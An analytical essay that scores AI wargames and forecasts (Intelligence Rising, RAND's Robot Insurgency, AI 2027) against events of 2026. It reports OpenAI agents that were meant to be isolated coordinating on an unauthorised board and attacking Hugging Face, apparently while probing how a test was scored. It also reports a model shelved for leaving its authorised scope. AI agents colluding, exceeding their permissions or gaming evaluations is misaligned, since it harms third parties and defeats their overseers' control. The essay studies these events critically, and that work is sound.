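Years of simulating fast AI progress did not fully prepare the games' facilitators for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that dramatic progress arriving in a product "with little warning" still surprised them at a gut level, though they could then reason about it calmly and adjust their work. They still find it hard to accept what continued progress at the game's pace would mean. Their calm reasoning is weak evidence that the games helped, since they cannot know how they would have reacted without them.

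*AI 2027* made forecasts that are easier to score. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then later gave a figure nearer 75%. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has an AI that writes software better than any person two years later. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028, while at 75% it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. This conversion is rough, because progress in the scenario speeds up over time and the pace of one year may not continue. An average of 65% could also mean that half of the measures were on schedule and the other half were at 30% of the predicted pace.

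This is a respectable result for a numerical forecast, although the forecasters graded themselves. But it tests their trend models much more than their tabletop exercises. They based the timeline mainly on extrapolating measurements such as the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and their forecasts for 2025 included benchmark scores, which players could not have worked out by negotiating.

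The exercises were more useful for questions such as how a president would respond to a superhuman AI programmer, or what a company would do after a theft. The AI Futures Project's current version of the exercise begins in April 2027, so it makes no predictions about 2025. As of October 2026, the parts of the scenario that the players influenced most could not yet be checked, because they cover later dates. The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, but the players did not make them, so their accuracy is not a reason to trust those parts.

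### Do companies delay for safety?

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team put off deployment over safety concerns, but OpenAI paused or delayed work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until 28 August, and Axios reported that month that it had paused another part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September after further incidents with its agents. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

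If the pattern means that AI companies don't delay for safety, the prediction was wrong. The shelved release is the clearest counterexample, since the company had a model, a planned date and strong competitors. But OpenAI did not always wait. Earlier in September it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the most dangerous level for cyberattacks under its own safety rules, though it limited who could use the model's full abilities.

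However, the facilitators were describing teams with radically transformative AI, which nobody says GPT-6.1 Astra is. If their observation applies only to such AI, the events of 2026 did not test it. A company that holds back one model for a few months may still refuse to wait when it believes the whole future is at stake.

The game also could not have recorded most of what OpenAI did. Each turn stands for two years, so a two-week pause is about 2% of a turn. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company. Teams in the game get no such warning, because they find out whether their most advanced system is safe only by deploying it. Designers could add a warning by letting a system cause a smaller accident before the final safety roll, then see whether teams begin to wait.

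### Does cooperation come only from above?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that cooperation in their games was hard and "usually only achieved through top down intervention", such as nationalisation or a partnership between government and companies. Three events in September 2026 are relevant to this claim.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Companies moved first here, so the pledges count slightly against the pattern. But the two companies have not agreed to slow down together, which was the difficult part in the games.

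On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The White House arranged it, so it looks more like government-led cooperation, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A facilitator of Intelligence Rising would probably not have counted it as the kind of intervention that worked in the games.

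In the third event, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Only governments could set this up, so it can't show whether companies cooperate without government involvement.

The accord loosely fits the pattern, and the pledges loosely contradict it. None of the three events required anyone to slow down or share safety work, so they didn't test the claim that matters, which is about competitors who actually do these things. The pattern would clearly fail if Anthropic and OpenAI jointly delayed their models without any government order or threat. If they tried and failed, and a law then made them do it, the pattern would have held.

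### Rogue agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, AI agents that nobody controls attack infrastructure around the world. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

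RAND's designers deserve some credit for taking seriously, in 2025, the idea that large numbers of agents might act together against their makers' wishes. Within about a year, some agents did. But the agents in RAND's scenario killed people, spread worldwide and began to take over factories, whereas OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored.

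The briefing included the agents' rebellion, so no player decided that it would happen. The attack partly matches that premise, but even a perfect match would have been a success for whoever wrote the scenario, and would not have tested how the players responded to it.

The players' main concern was finding out who was responsible, which they learn after a week in the scenario. The July attack also took about a week to trace. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. But the attack doesn't show that attribution is the main problem in such a crisis, because OpenAI still controlled its own records and could search them for the answer, and no government was deciding that week whether to retaliate.

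### Matches chosen afterwards

Robot Insurgency produced what looks like the closest match to later events. All four groups that played it wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. The next year, two months after a real incident with rogue agents, the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents.

The players said what they wanted, not what they thought would happen, so this was not a forecast that came true. They also wanted many other things, including better backups and electromagnetic pulse weapons. Anyone who compares a long list of wishes with a year of news will find a few that came true. The same problem applies to the twelve groups of recurring storylines in Intelligence Rising. If each had a 10% chance of resembling some event in 2026 by luck, there would be a 72% chance of at least one match, and one or two matches would be normal.

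Ambiguous wording makes it even easier to choose evidence that favors one side. The prediction that "companies don't delay for safety" was wrong on one reading and untested on another, and nobody had committed to either reading beforehand. A supporter of the games could accurately cite the rogue agents and the accord from 2026, while a critic could just as accurately cite the shelved model and Amodei's proposal from the same year.

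Designers can avoid this by turning their patterns into forecasts now. For example, they could give a probability that, by the end of 2028, a company will hold back a model for at least six months on safety grounds while a competitor sells one of similar ability. They would need to name someone who hadn't helped run the games to judge whether the abilities are similar. If they gave twenty such forecasts a 90% probability each and only twelve came true, they would know that the games had made them overconfident or had failed to correct their overconfidence.

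If people who had only read the rules did equally well on the same questions, the games would have added nothing to the forecasts.
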